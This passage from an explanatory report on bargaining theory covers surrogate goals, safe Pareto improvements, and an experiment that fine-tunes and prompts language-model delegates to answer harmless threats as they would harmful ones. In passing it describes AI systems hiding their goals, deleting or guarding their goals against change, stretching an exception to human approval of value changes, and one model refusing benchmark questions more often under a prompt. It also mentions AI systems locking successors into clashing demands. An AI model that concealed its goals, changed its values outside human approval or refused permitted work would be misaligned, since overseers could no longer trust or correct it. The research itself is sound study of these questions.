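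The pledge is a modern version of the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, who also promised a payment under conditions meant never to arise. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) study the general effects of such pledges. They define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could secure if nobody else could make pledges. With two players, an equilibrium of the original game survives when players can make pledges only if it gives each player at least their solo payoff.

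In the ten-unit game, each player's solo payoff is 6. Player 1, for example, can pledge to pay 10 units to player 2 whenever player 1 demands anything other than 6. Player 1 will then demand 6, and player 2's best reply is 4. Since the two solo payoffs add up to 12, more than the 10 units available, none of the three exact divisions survives, not even (5, 5). If both players make this pledge, both demand 6 and get nothing. In any equilibrium, players choose their pledges at random.

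Pledges that would lead to a good outcome can fail because one person gains by pledging something else. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two people can each contribute to something that benefits both. They get 2 each if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. Both will contribute if each pledges to pay the other 2 for contributing. But if the second person makes this pledge, the first does better by instead pledging to pay the second slightly more than 1 for each contribution, including the first's own. The first then has no reason to contribute but the second still does, so the first gets almost 3 and the second almost nothing.

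The trouble arises because a pledge binds without the other player's consent. Paltseva and Ellingsen's *Confining the Coase Theorem* studies negotiated contracts instead, and finds that with two players all consistent equilibria are efficient. With more players, this result can fail if people are free to stay out of the negotiations. Even with two, an efficient contract can leave a player worse off than the default, for example with 5 units instead of 6.

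Geffner and colleagues consider two ways to restore consent. In the first, the players vote once the pledges are public, and a single objection cancels them all. The second is for settings where nobody can cancel a binding pledge. Players make small pledges in rounds, with a cap on each, and another round begins only if everyone agrees.

In one example, two players can stay at (0, 0) or move to an outcome worth 10 to player 1 and −3 to player 2. Player 1 pledges 1 unit in each of six rounds, which turns the second outcome into (4, 3). If anyone departs from the plan, both stop and stay at (0, 0). The cap keeps each pledge small enough for this threat to remain workable.

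Geffner and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind can reach any division of the highest total that gives every player more than the original equilibrium. The result requires that the original equilibrium be robust to small changes in the payoffs and that the cap be low enough. The fully mixed equilibrium of the ten-unit game, which gives each player an expected payoff of 4, meets the robustness condition. With a low enough cap, the players could therefore move from it to (5, 5), or to any other division of the 10 units that gives both more than 4.

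The players would first have to agree that they would otherwise play the fully mixed equilibrium. A player 1 who expects (6, 4) by default gains nothing from a series of pledges that ends in (5, 5), and can stop it by refusing to continue after the first round.

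## Surrogate goals, and a test with language-model agents

Token contracts take effect only when both players sign. A player who expects threats can also act alone, by giving their delegate a surrogate goal. This added goal makes the delegate respond to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one. If the other side then makes the harmless threat and the delegate refuses, carrying out the threat does no real damage.

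A threat is less symmetrical than the ten-unit game. The threatener makes a demand, the target concedes or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener chooses whether to carry out the threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) describes this as a two-stage game. If the target concedes, the target loses R and the threatener gains R. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses T, which is larger than R, and the threatener loses C. If the threatener backs off after a refusal, both get 0.

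If everybody knows that C is positive, the target should refuse, because the threatener would only lose C by carrying out the threat after the demand has failed. But some threateners gain from following through, for example in reputation, and the target can't always tell which ones. In Baumann's model, the target gives in only if R is less than T multiplied by the probability that the threatener will follow through. If R is 200 and T is 500, the target gives in when this probability is above 40 per cent. At 30 per cent the target is right to refuse, but still suffers the full harm three times in ten.

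### Burned money in place of hostile advertising

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on ads attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the attack ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and should work just as well. The following table adds illustrative payoffs.

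| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Value to Bob's delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delegate gives in | 200 | −200 | −200 |
| The delegate refuses and Alice buys the advertisements | −100 | −500 | −500 |
| The delegate refuses and Alice burns $100 | −100 | 0 | −500 |

Suppose the delegate gives in to either threat 70 per cent of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses. She expects to gain 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = 110 from either threat. Bob expects to lose 290 if she threatens to advertise, but only 140 if she threatens to burn money. That 140 is his expected loss from giving in, which a surrogate goal isn't meant to prevent.

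The scheme needs the false value of −500 in the last row, just as the parliaments in the desert dispute needed their delegates to treat an unarmed clash as a war. If the delegate knew only that burned money does Bob no harm, it would refuse every threat to burn money, and Alice would go back to threatening Bob with advertisements.

Alice must also have no other use for the advertisements. If she wanted to run them anyway to attract customers, burning money would not be a substitute for them.

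Bob could instead commit his delegate never to give in, but that would make Alice worse off. He could also offer her a fixed sum to leave him alone, but to choose the sum he would have to estimate how she would otherwise treat him. A surrogate goal avoids both problems, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. Other SPIs have the same advantage over agreements based on a forecast.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Oesterheld later developed the more general and formal theory of SPIs. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

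In a stranger example, from Baumann's 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, somebody who fears death threats starts to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead. Such spheres hardly ever occur otherwise, so the new goal doesn't distract the person from anything else. Baumann also suggests a goal that takes effect only when somebody makes a threat, though this requires a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade.

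### Getting the threatener to switch

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that the delegate cares about it. Otherwise, she will threaten to advertise, as before. The delegate still has its original goals and responds as it always did, so Bob is no worse off than if he had done nothing.

Alice may be hard to convince, because she knows that Bob would gain from merely pretending that his delegate had the new goal. Once a delegate really has the goal, it has a reason to hide it, since threateners can exploit only a goal they know about. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it.

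Baumann describes a further difficulty in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. People infer what others care about largely from what they do. A delegate that often spends money to protect Bob's business shows that it cares about the business. If it never spends anything to stop people burning money, it gives no evidence that it cares about preventing this, but spending money on it wastes Bob's resources. Baumann hopes that designers can build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

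The delegate must also concede exactly as often as before. If it gave in to the harmless threat only 60 per cent of the time, Alice would expect 80 from that threat and would keep threatening to advertise. If it gave in 80 per cent of the time, she would expect 140, and extortion would be more profitable than before. Baumann calls the ideal "threatener-neutral". A change that made threats less profitable might provoke threateners into punishing people who adopt it by targeting something they really care about.

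If the two threats are exactly equal, Alice has no reason to switch, so DiGiovanni describes a delegate that cares slightly more about the surrogate. It might respond to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertising. Alice then saves a dollar whenever the delegate refuses, and her expected payoff rises from 110 to 110.30. This makes the scheme only approximately an SPI, because cheaper threats could lead Alice to demand very slightly more.

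Bob could also make his delegate a little less likely to give in to threats of advertising. But if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, the delegate would respond differently to the threats she still made. Oesterheld and colleagues left this version out of their experiment partly for that reason.

A tiny incentive isn't enough if Alice has doubts. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the surrogate goal is a ruse and that the delegate will refuse any threat to burn money. Threatening to burn $100 is then worth only 89 to her, compared with 110 for threatening to advertise. To offset this, the delegate would have to treat a threat to burn about $43 like a threat of $100 in advertising. DiGiovanni allows for a larger ratio like this when the commitment isn't fully credible.

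Alice might also make both threats at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that can grow without limit, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten a larger sphere, or in this case a larger fire.

Threats that affect several people are harder to deflect. Someone who threatens to kill a person also puts pressure on that person's family. If each relative has a different surrogate goal, no single harmless threat puts the same pressure on all of them, so the threatener may prefer the original threat. The relatives would have to coordinate their surrogate goals, even though the choice is arbitrary.

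The new goal also has to last. Once a delegate cares about burned money, it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Yudkowsky thought this made the idea fail. Baumann disagrees because the delegate could commit to not changing its goals again, but admits that it isn't clear how to implement this.

### When Alice knows more than Bob

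So far Bob has known what each threat would cost Alice. In reality, hostile advertising might damage her reputation, and only she may know by how much. In the 2019 model, she threatens the surrogate only if carrying out that threat would cost her less. Bob's expected gain from adopting the surrogate goal is then

p × T × P(Alice prefers the surrogate),

where p is the probability that she carries out a threat. In the example, p is 0.3 and T is 500, so Bob gains 150 if she is sure to switch, and 75 if there is an even chance that she will.

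Bob can make Alice more likely to switch by choosing a surrogate that costs her less to threaten, but this weakens his bargaining position. Baumann measures the effect with the Nash bargaining solution, which sets the settlement payment at (T − C)/2 when the threat is fully credible. With the numbers in the table, Bob pays (500 − 100)/2 = 200. If threatening the surrogate would cost Alice only 60, he pays 220 whenever they settle.

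In Baumann's numerical example, Alice's private payoffs from carrying out the two threats follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. If the averages are equal, she prefers the surrogate threat half the time. The formulas give the following results, calculated here for a fully credible threat.

| Average advantage of the surrogate to Alice | Chance that she prefers it | Bob's expected bargaining loss |
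|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |

Bob can't make the loss arbitrarily small and still expect to deflect nearly every threat. A surrogate goal is therefore not an SPI in this setting. If Bob would have paid 200 by default and now pays 220, he is worse off. He may still want the surrogate goal, because the harm it prevents could be far greater than anything he gives up in bargaining. Whether he expects to be better off on average depends on how likely he thinks the worst outcomes are.

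Alice may also be unsure how much the delegate cares about burned money. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) shows that her choice of threat then depends on her attitude to risk. If she mainly wants to avoid making a threat that turns out to be worthless, she may keep to the original threat even though the surrogate looks slightly more promising on average. In one example calculated with Baumann's formula, where the surrogate is moderately uncertain (a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale), it has to look about 2.7 times as promising on average before she switches. A threatener who profits most from very vulnerable targets may instead prefer the uncertain surrogate even if it looks a little worse on average.

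### Teaching a language model to respond alike

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether an agent built on a language model can respond to harmless threats as it does to harmful ones. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for an entry in its online directory. In the default version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has an irrelevant threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model has to give in or refuse.

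The researchers compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt.** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt one, and examples that show which threats count.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on threats to burn money, paired with answers to the corresponding default threats.
- **Three steps.** One request to the model asks whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second request has the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten text.
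- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three requests are separate to keep the original threat out of the prompt when the model decides. If the prompt revealed that the threat is harmless, the model might be less likely to give in, and a prompt full of game theory might make it answer like a game theorist. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model is guaranteed to respond as it would to the default threat.

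For each scenario, the researchers compared the delegate's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat, after the change, with its original probability of giving in to the default threat. They squared the difference and averaged the squares over all scenarios. They compared each scenario separately because a delegate could give in too often in half the scenarios and too rarely in the other half, and still match the original rate overall. Experiments with people don't allow such a direct comparison.

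They estimated these probabilities from 20 answers per scenario. Chance alone produces some difference between two such estimates, so they subtracted the amount expected from chance. Suppose a model gives in to one threat 14 times out of 20 and to the other 11 times. The squared difference is 0.0225, but the correction is about 0.0241, so the estimate is slightly below zero. A gap of three answers is therefore no evidence of a real difference. A true average of 0.001 would correspond to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

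### What worked

Fine-tuning gave the closest match, and the three-step method was nearly as close. The simple prompt did much worse. This ranking was the same across the models tested. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method detectably changed responses to default threats, but the simple prompt changed them considerably.

The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. They tried training answers from GPT-3.5 itself and from the more capable GPT-4, and GPT-3.5's own answers worked better. Both sets of answers discussed the default threat and never mentioned burning money or surrogate goals. Training on them worked surprisingly well, even though this could have confused the model. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method produced valid results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

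A surrogate goal should change only responses to surrogate threats. The fine-tuned models and the three-step method generally did well with irrelevant threats, where the aim was not to give in more often than before. The effects of the simple prompt varied between models.

A delegate might also start protecting banknotes when nobody is making a threat, for instance by campaigning against an art installation that burns them. To check for this, the researchers built a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn. In 266, somebody plans to burn it, and in 950 the danger is accidental. Some scenarios use "threat" to mean danger, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash.

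With the three-step method, the probability of acting to save the money changed by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. With the simple prompt, it changed by a little over 5 points if the model could reason in writing before answering, and by more than 10 if it couldn't. The researchers think a change of more than 10 points would be unacceptable in most situations. Fine-tuned models that also received the simple prompt changed by about 9 points. Fine-tuning matched the threats best but changed other behaviour more than the three-step method did.

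The researchers also ran standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the scores. The simple prompt did not lower GPT-4's scores, but it lowered those of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a lot, apparently because the model refused to answer more questions. On a test of truthfulness, only the simple prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. None of the methods much changed which statements about goals and values the models agreed with, but the simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often.

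Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these error and refusal rates don't describe current systems. But the method's main advantage doesn't depend on the model. If the first step correctly finds no threat to burn money, the model receives the original text and responds as it would have without the method.

### What a threatener would make of it

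The experiment shows that a delegate's responses to two kinds of threat can be made to match closely, at least when it can only give in or refuse. It doesn't show how often language models give in to extortion. Some models never gave in at first, and even strong ones often treated pointless threats like real ones, so the researchers instructed the models to ignore silly threats and give in to highly effective ones.

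Matching would be harder if the delegate had more options. A delegate facing hostile advertisements could run favourable ones in reply, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A threat against one player might also draw in a third player, whom the harmless version would not affect.

The threats also came from written scenarios, so no threatener had to choose between them. The experiment therefore can't show whether Alice would switch to threatening to burn money, or whether she would believe that the delegate cared about it. With the three-step method, she would have to trust the software that detects and rewrites her threat, because the model that makes the decision has no surrogate goal. Bob has a reason to switch that software off once she has threatened to burn money, since he would then lose nothing by refusing. Fine-tuning builds the response into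 the model, but Bob could still replace the model.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. Such a test could include threateners who choose their threats and decide whether to trust the delegate. It could also let the delegate's owner respond to the fact that refusals have become harmless. This experiment used the model's original responses as the standard to match, but an owner who knows about the change might prefer a tougher delegate.

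## Does a softer breakdown make players demand more?

Once a refusal does no real harm, a delegate's owner has a reason to want a tougher delegate. Every scheme that makes conflict less destructive creates this kind of temptation. Economists call it moral hazard, after the tendency of insured people to take fewer precautions. An SPI leaves nobody worse off for any given pair of demands, but players who expect a milder breakdown may make different demands.

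### A doomsday device and a milder fight

In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems clash over the values of a successor. System A demands 50 per cent of the influence and system B demands 80 per cent, and renegotiation replaces B's doomsday device with a fight for control. Given those demands, both sides clearly gain. DiGiovanni sets aside the further conditions that would make each side want to join, one of which concerns how B came to demand 80 per cent.

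A softer breakdown can leave both sides worse off by making a high demand less risky, as these made-up payoffs show. Suppose all of the influence is worth 100, the device leaves each side with −100, and a fight without it is worth 10 to each. A would accept a demand for 50. B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that A would also accept a demand for 80. If a refusal leads to doomsday, demanding 80 is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100 = 26 to B, so B asks for 50. If a refusal leads only to a fight, demanding 80 is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59, so B asks for 80. If A then refuses, each side gets 10 instead of 50.

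The fallback leaves each side 110 better off if B would have demanded 80 anyway, but 40 worse off if B demands 80 only because of the fallback. The programs and the final outcome look the same in both cases.

### The ten-unit game with a fallback of 4

This can also happen in the ten-unit game. Suppose the players replace their payoffs from every clash with (4, 4), the payoffs of the Pareto meet minimum (PMM).

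| | Player 2 demands 4 | Player 2 demands 5 | Player 2 demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Player 1 demands 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Player 1 demands 6** | 6, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

The three exact divisions are still equilibria, but (6, 6) is now one too, because a player facing a demand of 6 gets 4 whatever they ask for.

Suppose the players would settle on (4, 6) without the fallback. Player 1 asks for 4 because a larger demand would bring nothing. With the fallback, player 1 loses nothing by demanding more and might gain if player 2 relents. If player 1 raises the demand to 6, the outcome changes from (4, 6) to (4, 4), and player 2 loses 2 units.

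The temptation is weaker than under the announced 5–5 compromise, where demanding 6 was always better than demanding 4. Here, demanding 6 is better only if the other player might demand 4. The case for the PMM was that a player gains nothing by refusing a deal and falling back on it. In this game, the player also loses nothing by refusing, which removes the fear of loss that made player 1 concede.

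With a smaller fallback, players would keep some of that fear. Suppose each player gets b units after a clash, where b is at most 4, and let p₄ and p₅ be the probabilities that the other player demands 4 and 5. Demanding 6 is then the best choice if p₄ is greater than both (4 − b)/(6 − b) and (5 − b) × p₅. The table gives these thresholds for several values of b.

| Each player's payoff after a clash | p₄ must be greater than | and greater than |
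|---|---|---|
| −5 | 82% | 10 × p₅ |
| 0 | 67% | 5 × p₅ |
| 3 | 33% | 2 × p₅ |
| 4 | 0% | p₅ |

So the incentive to demand more grows gradually as breakdown becomes milder. With b = 3, (6, 6) isn't an equilibrium, because a player who faces a demand of 6 does better to ask for 4. But a player who is unsure what the other will demand has more reason to ask for 6 than if breakdown were harsher.

Higher demands can cancel the whole benefit of the fallback. In the fully mixed equilibrium of the original game, each player expects 4 units. Giving each player 4 when their demands clash would raise this to about 4.37 if the demands stayed the same. But a player who expects the other to keep mixing as before now gets about 5.33 on average by demanding 6, compared with 4.8 by demanding 5. If both players reason this way, both demand 6 and each gets 4, the same as they expected without the fallback.

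The players may also settle on (5, 5). If each realises that the other no longer has a reason to demand 4, demanding 5 is at least as good as demanding 6. That outcome would improve on the mixed equilibrium, though a player who would have received 6 by default still loses a unit.

Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects often responded to their breakdown payoffs less than theory predicts, so people might raise their demands less than these calculations suggest. A program that works out its best reply would respond as much as theory predicts.

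Equilibrium theory doesn't settle the question either, since (5, 5) and (6, 6) are both equilibria. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, doubts that AI bargainers would reach an equilibrium, because each would need accurate beliefs about the other's strategy. Past dealings may be a poor guide if they involved lower stakes. DiGiovanni suggests asking what beliefs the bargainers could plausibly hold, and what each would do given those beliefs.

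### Conditions on how players choose their demands

A player who foresees this might refuse an SPI unless the other side's demands meet some condition. DiGiovanni's agenda describes several such conditions. In each case, a player starts with a base program, such as "demand 6", and the SPI adds something to it, such as a fallback after a clash.

- Demand preservation means that the program makes the same demands with the addition as without it.
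- Participation independence means that, in addition, the player would have chosen the same base program if the other side had not joined the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence means that the program preserves demands and that the player would have chosen the same base program if they had believed beforehand that the other side would not join.

A renegotiation program preserves the demands of its base program by construction, but moral hazard can still affect which base program the player chooses.

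A player can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni's example is a player who demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if they had known the other side wouldn't join.

This can happen in the ten-unit game. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will demand 4, 5 or 6 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without a fallback, a demand of 5 brings player 1 an average of 4.5 units and a demand of 6 brings only 3.6. Now suppose player 1 has a program with the (4, 4) fallback and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that player 2 will join, whatever player 2 demands. A demand of 5 then brings an average of 4.82 units and a demand of 6 brings 4.88, so player 1 demands 6.

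Player 1 demands 6 whether or not player 2 joins the SPI. If player 2 demands 5, both get 4 if player 2 has joined and nothing otherwise, so player 2 is right to join. But if nobody had thought of the SPI, both would have demanded 5 and received it.

Participation independence means that a player's decision to join doesn't cause the other side to demand more, so their bargaining position is no worse than if they had refused. DiGiovanni and colleagues' 2024 model satisfies this condition automatically, because the players choose their programs independently.

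Foreknowledge independence protects people from the side effects of expecting an SPI. If a developer builds an SPI into an AI system and the system demands more as a result, conflict with systems that don't use SPIs becomes more likely, and those conflicts have no fallback. DiGiovanni writes that the exact argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, although some researchers consider it important. Both definitions in the agenda are working versions that may change.

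Neither condition stops an outsider from bargaining harder against players who use SPIs. To rule that out, DiGiovanni relies on assumptions about players' beliefs, and Finnveden's objection gives reason to doubt those assumptions. The conditions can also be hard to verify, especially foreknowledge independence, which depends on what the other side would have chosen with different beliefs.

A surrogate goal might make verification easier. If a player gives an AI system such a goal and then lets it do all the bargaining, the other side may only need to verify that the system's goal has changed. Whether this is enough is one of the agenda's open questions.

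### Kovařík's caravan

The researcher Vojta Kovařík objects that people who study SPIs usually take the delegates as given and ask what happens when their owners change the rules. But owners who know that such a change is coming may choose different delegates.

In Kovařík's example, a merchant's caravan carries goods worth 10 through a forest with bandits. The merchant and the bandits each spend 1 on food, but bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage instead. If armed bandits demand a share and the caravan gives in, goods worth 2 get trampled and each side ends up with 3. If the caravan resists, the goods are lost, both sides suffer injuries, and each ends up with −2.

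One possible SPI is for the bandits to come unarmed and the caravan to treat them as if they were armed. If the caravan gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side ends up with 4. If it resists, it keeps everything and ends up with 9, while the bandits get nothing and end up with −1 because of the food.

The merchant now has to decide whether to tell the caravan to give in or resist. Suppose a share e of the bandits still carry weapons. Giving in to everyone brings 4(1 − e) + 3e on average, and resisting everyone brings 9(1 − e) − 2e, so resisting is better if e is less than 1/2. Once most bandits have disarmed, the merchant does best to order the caravan to resist, and the bandits' payoff falls from 3 to −1.

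Bandits who foresee this will keep their weapons. If the merchant expects them to come unarmed, the caravan will resist and people will get hurt, which the SPI should have prevented.

This can happen without anyone planning it. If merchants copy whoever earns the most, more caravans will resist once unarmed bandits are common. Merchants may also come to favour tougher guards without realising why.

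The same shift would harm the threatener in the case of hostile advertising. In Baumann's bargaining model, Bob pays Alice 200 to settle a fully credible threat. If Bob, knowing that burned money does him no harm, quietly has his delegate treat it as a loss of 300 instead of 500, the payment falls to 100. Alice would then do better to threaten him with advertisements instead.

Kovařík concludes that SPIs work fully as intended only if everybody otherwise behaves as though SPIs did not exist. To illustrate this, he imagines a fairy who appears after the delegates have left and offers the players a contract that nobody could have foreseen. The contract can't have influenced the choice of delegates, but players who already know about SPIs could choose their delegates differently.

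### Oesterheld's reply

Oesterheld agrees that the problem is real, and says he and others who work on SPIs already knew of it. For example, he says the scheme could go wrong if he plans to have an AI system manage his resources in 20 years and, in the meantime, makes many decisions differently because he knows it will use surrogate goals. But he thinks the condition is easier to meet than Kovařík suggests.

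One such case is an agent that changes its own goals immediately, so that the new goals guide all its later decisions. Another is an isolated dispute. Suppose two people send lawyers to negotiate and sign contracts that pay each lawyer only according to the altered payoffs. Even if the lawyers know that a clash would do no real harm, and even if a client begs the lawyer never to give in, the lawyer still earns the most by negotiating as though a clash would do harm.

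The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer. Oesterheld replies that people often use the lawyer they already have, and that it is hard to tell how aggressive a lawyer is. Kovařík suspects that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise.

Another possible answer is for the caravan to make a stronger commitment, by first working out how it would respond if all bandits carried weapons and then responding that way to everyone. Kovařík accepts that this would remove the incentive to resist more, but doesn't see how anyone could make such a commitment. A world in which bandits never came unarmed might have had a very different history, so what the caravan would have done there is unclear. He finds the commitment more realistic for some advanced AI systems.

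Kovařík and Oesterheld therefore agree on most of the logic and disagree mainly about how often the condition holds. The condition is most plausible when the players chose their delegates before they knew about the SPI and can't replace them, and least plausible when players keep meeting new opponents and choose new delegates as they learn.

### The justification gap

Even if the SPI doesn't affect the players' demands, a player may have a better option than joining it. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare an SPI with one default, in which each player tells a delegate to play the original game as well as possible. Oesterheld later pointed out that an instruction can be better than this default without being better than every other instruction the player could give. He calls this a gap in the justification for SPIs.

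The desert dispute is an example, worked out for this report. Under the SPI, Aliceland expects a payoff of 1 if the delegates play the symmetric equilibrium. But its parliament could instead tell its delegate to value war at +1 rather than −3, and let Bobbesia see the instruction. Since both countries are sure to arm, demanding the desert is now better for Aliceland's delegate whatever Bobbesia's delegate does. Bobbesia's delegate therefore refrains, which brings it 0 rather than the −3 of a war, and Aliceland gets 2.

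This follows from the same assumption about dominated actions that Oesterheld and Conitzer use to derive the SPI. The aggressive instruction isn't safe for Bobbesia, but Aliceland's parliament may not mind. If Bobbesia's parliament also gives an aggressive instruction and neither parliament sees the other's in time, both delegates demand the desert and the countries go to war.

The guarantee compares the new game Γˢ only with the original game Γ, not with any other game Γ* the players could have told their delegates to play. DiGiovanni describes two ways to deal with this limitation.

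One approach is to look for a change that improves on any programs the players might have used, not just on a particular default. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs are meant to do this. If Aliceland would rather submit an aggressive program, that program becomes the base, and the fallback applies only if the base leads to a clash. Aliceland can therefore bargain aggressively and still join the SPI.

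This closes much of the gap, but it relies on nobody punishing a player for renegotiating. It also makes the choice of base program more important, because a parliament that expects a fallback has less reason to avoid the aggressive program. The result holds for every base program, including one that the player would never have chosen without the fallback.

The other answer is to make the decisions in a fixed order, which Oesterheld calls decision factorization. A player adopts a surrogate goal before deciding whether to make other commitments. Whoever makes the later decisions cares about the harmless threat as much as the real one, and so has no reason to take more risks when the threat is harmless. A player who sets demands first knows that a clash won't hurt them, and so has a reason to demand more.

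Adopting the surrogate goal first helps with both moral hazard and the justification gap, so this is the more promising answer where it is feasible. But it requires a player who has made no relevant commitments yet and who hands over every later decision. A government that gives its negotiating system a surrogate goal but keeps control of the army doesn't meet the second condition. The player must also prefer adopting the goal first to making an aggressive commitment first, and the factorization by itself doesn't explain why they would.

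### Two agents that each lock in 60 per cent

The order of decisions also matters more directly. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent, and the demands clash because neither system has verified in time what the other has done.

A player can avoid a clash by waiting to read the other's program before choosing their own, but this may lead the other to demand more. DiGiovanni imagines that Alice has registered her program on a trusted server, where Bob can read it before he chooses his. Her program may be able to detect whether he looked, and she has a reason to make it demand more if he did, because someone who looks first is probably willing to adapt. Alice could also watch the server and lock in a high demand once Bob has read her program.

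Bob could instead promise to back down. His program might demand 6 but accept 4 if Alice's demand is incompatible. If Alice can read this promise, she can demand 6 and be sure of getting it.

Whether Bob should promise to back down depends on how likely Alice is to yield without the promise. Suppose she will demand either 4 or 6. If Bob makes the promise, she demands 6 and he gets 4. If he commits to 6 unconditionally, he gets 6 when she yields and nothing when she doesn't. The unconditional commitment is better on average if he thinks the probability that she will yield is above 2/3. If each of them loses 5 units in a clash, the probability has to be above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. A milder breakdown therefore makes Bob less willing to promise to back down and more willing to demand 6.

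If Alice reasons in the same way, both can end up committed to 6, although each could have made a promise that would have prevented the clash. DiGiovanni argues only that being able to make conditional commitments doesn't guarantee that the players will avoid such clashes, not that clashes are inevitable or that the risk is worth taking.

Some people expect highly capable agents to avoid this because they will reason alike. Each could then treat its own choice of a fair demand as strong evidence that the other will make the same choice. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different approximations.

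A renegotiation program is harder to exploit than a promise to back down. Bob's program changes its behaviour only if Alice's program makes the same demands as it would have made against his base program. If her program demands more because his renegotiates, she loses the fallback. The fallback also need not give her what she demanded. If she demands 6, she gets 6 against the promise but at most 4 against a program with the (4, 4) fallback, which she could have had by demanding 4.

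Like the proposed repair for Finnveden's objection, this check doesn't catch Alice if she demands 6 from everybody because she expects most of them to have a fallback. It therefore doesn't enforce foreknowledge independence.

### Early commitments that rule out a later SPI

If each successor has an instruction to demand 60 per cent and accept nothing else, the successors cannot use an SPI discovered the next day. The instruction could have allowed a fallback if both sides later accepted one. DiGiovanni calls the loss of such options lock-out, and distinguishes cases where the players can no longer carry out an SPI from cases where they still can but no longer want to.

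A sensible precaution can have the first effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wipes out humanity, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system has no way to consult a human. The exception would need careful wording, since a system might use it to justify other changes or wrongly conclude that it can't reach anyone.

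A player might also commit to ignoring every SPI offer, believing that responding means moving second and that whoever moves second gets exploited. DiGiovanni finds this unconvincing unless someone can explain how responding to the particular offer would make the player worse off. Refusing to respond keeps a player from giving in to a demand, but when the offer is a fallback, refusing may gain the player nothing and lose them protection from the worst outcome.

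The second kind of lock-out depends on open theoretical questions. DiGiovanni reports that the main argument for joining doesn't seem to require simultaneous commitments, but if the argument is weaker for a player who moves second, waiting too long could remove the reason to join. Surrogate goals may have to come before every other bargaining commitment, especially if players insist on foreknowledge independence. A developer who delays all commitments to keep every option open could therefore lose the option of using a surrogate goal, if the system makes its first demands before anyone has given it one.
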